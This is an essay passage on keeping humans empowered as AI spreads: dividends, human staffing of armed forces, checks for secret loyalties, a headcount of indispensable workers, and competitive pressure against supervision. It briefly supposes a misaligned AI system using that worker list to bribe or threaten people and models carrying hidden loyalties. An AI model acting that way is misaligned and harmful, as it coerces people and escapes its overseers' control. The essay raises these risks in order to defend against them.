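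Public ownership would give people a share of AI companies' profits without a new tax each year. Alaska's oil fund is a small precedent. The state invests part of its oil income in the fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Alaskans can vote out a governor who does that, and he still needs many of them to work. People who depended on a dividend but had no other leverage would be in a weaker position. Shares in each person's own name would be harder to cut, but people who needed money might sell them.

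Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine would rather keep people productive than support them with payments. They want safeguards that make powerful AI less dangerous without concentrating control of it, AI tools that make ordinary people more useful, and stronger democratic institutions. Spreading the tools widely could keep many small firms in business for years, but it would stop helping once AI worked better without people. Their case would then depend on the institutions.

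### Keeping the power to refuse

Limits on automating the police and the army would keep people in those forces who can refuse an order. Without such limits, one obedient operator with 600 armed drones could replace 600 soldiers.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want military AI to obey the law instead of whoever gives the order, and want control of it divided so that no small group commands most of the force. They also want outside experts to check models for secret loyalties, and AI companies to forbid their systems from helping with a coup. These safeguards would still allow an army to use AI for supply and repair. US military policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't specify what levels are appropriate, and the defence department can rewrite it. A law that set a minimum number of people for each armed machine would be cruder but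 easier to check.

Such limits might leave a democracy with a slower army than a dictatorship that ignored them. This objection is weaker for the police, who don't have to fight a foreign rival, so a country could keep its police force human even if it automated its air defences.

### Counting the people AI still needs

Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence AI has in the economy, culture and politics, so that governments can react before people lose theirs. They also suggest limits on the assets AI systems can own, taxes on AI income that pay for human participation, and AI representatives that argue for people's interests. An AI representative might help someone who can't follow a fast negotiation, but she would have to trust it because she couldn't follow what it was doing there either.

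The headcount that Cotra proposed in her debate with Lee would be one of the more useful measurements. Governments could collect it each year from chip makers, utilities and data centres, much as they collect employment statistics. They could also agree in advance how to respond if it fell to certain levels. For example, below a million, new automation at the remaining sites might need a licence.

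The count could also be misused. An owner could use a detailed list of the last indispensable workers to decide whose jobs to automate next, and a misaligned AI system could use it to decide whom to bribe or threaten. A statistics office could publish only the total, but it would still have to protect the list from AI systems that are good at hacking.

### Lax countries and faster rivals

How easily a company can escape a rule depends on what the rule applies to. A company can change its place of registration with some paperwork, so rules on who may control it are easy to avoid. Moving a data centre takes years and costs billions. A power station that supplies Ohio has to be connected to Ohio's grid, so the people who staff it are under American law wherever its owner is registered. Rules on what may be sold are also hard to escape by moving. The EU AI Act can apply to a foreign company if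 people in the EU use its system's output, and few companies would give up such a large market to avoid hiring supervisors.

Speed is harder to deal with, because even light supervision can slow a company greatly. Suppose AI makes 95% of a firm's work 100 times faster, and people must still do the other 5% at their old pace. By Amdahl's law, the firm becomes about 17 times faster. A rival that replaces those people with AI too becomes 100 times faster. The supervised firm would still lose to that rival, despite being far more productive than any company today.

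Kulveit and colleagues describe this pressure, and voluntary promises are unlikely to withstand it. A national law can remove the pressure between firms in one country by slowing them all equally. Human approval also takes less time if the law requires it only for the few actions that nobody can undo, such as starting a much more powerful training run or giving an AI system control of weapons. Removing the pressure between countries would take an agreement that each government could check. Inspectors could fairly easily confirm that a foreign data centre had a crew that could cut its power, but would find it much harder to confirm that anyone there understood what the machines were doing.
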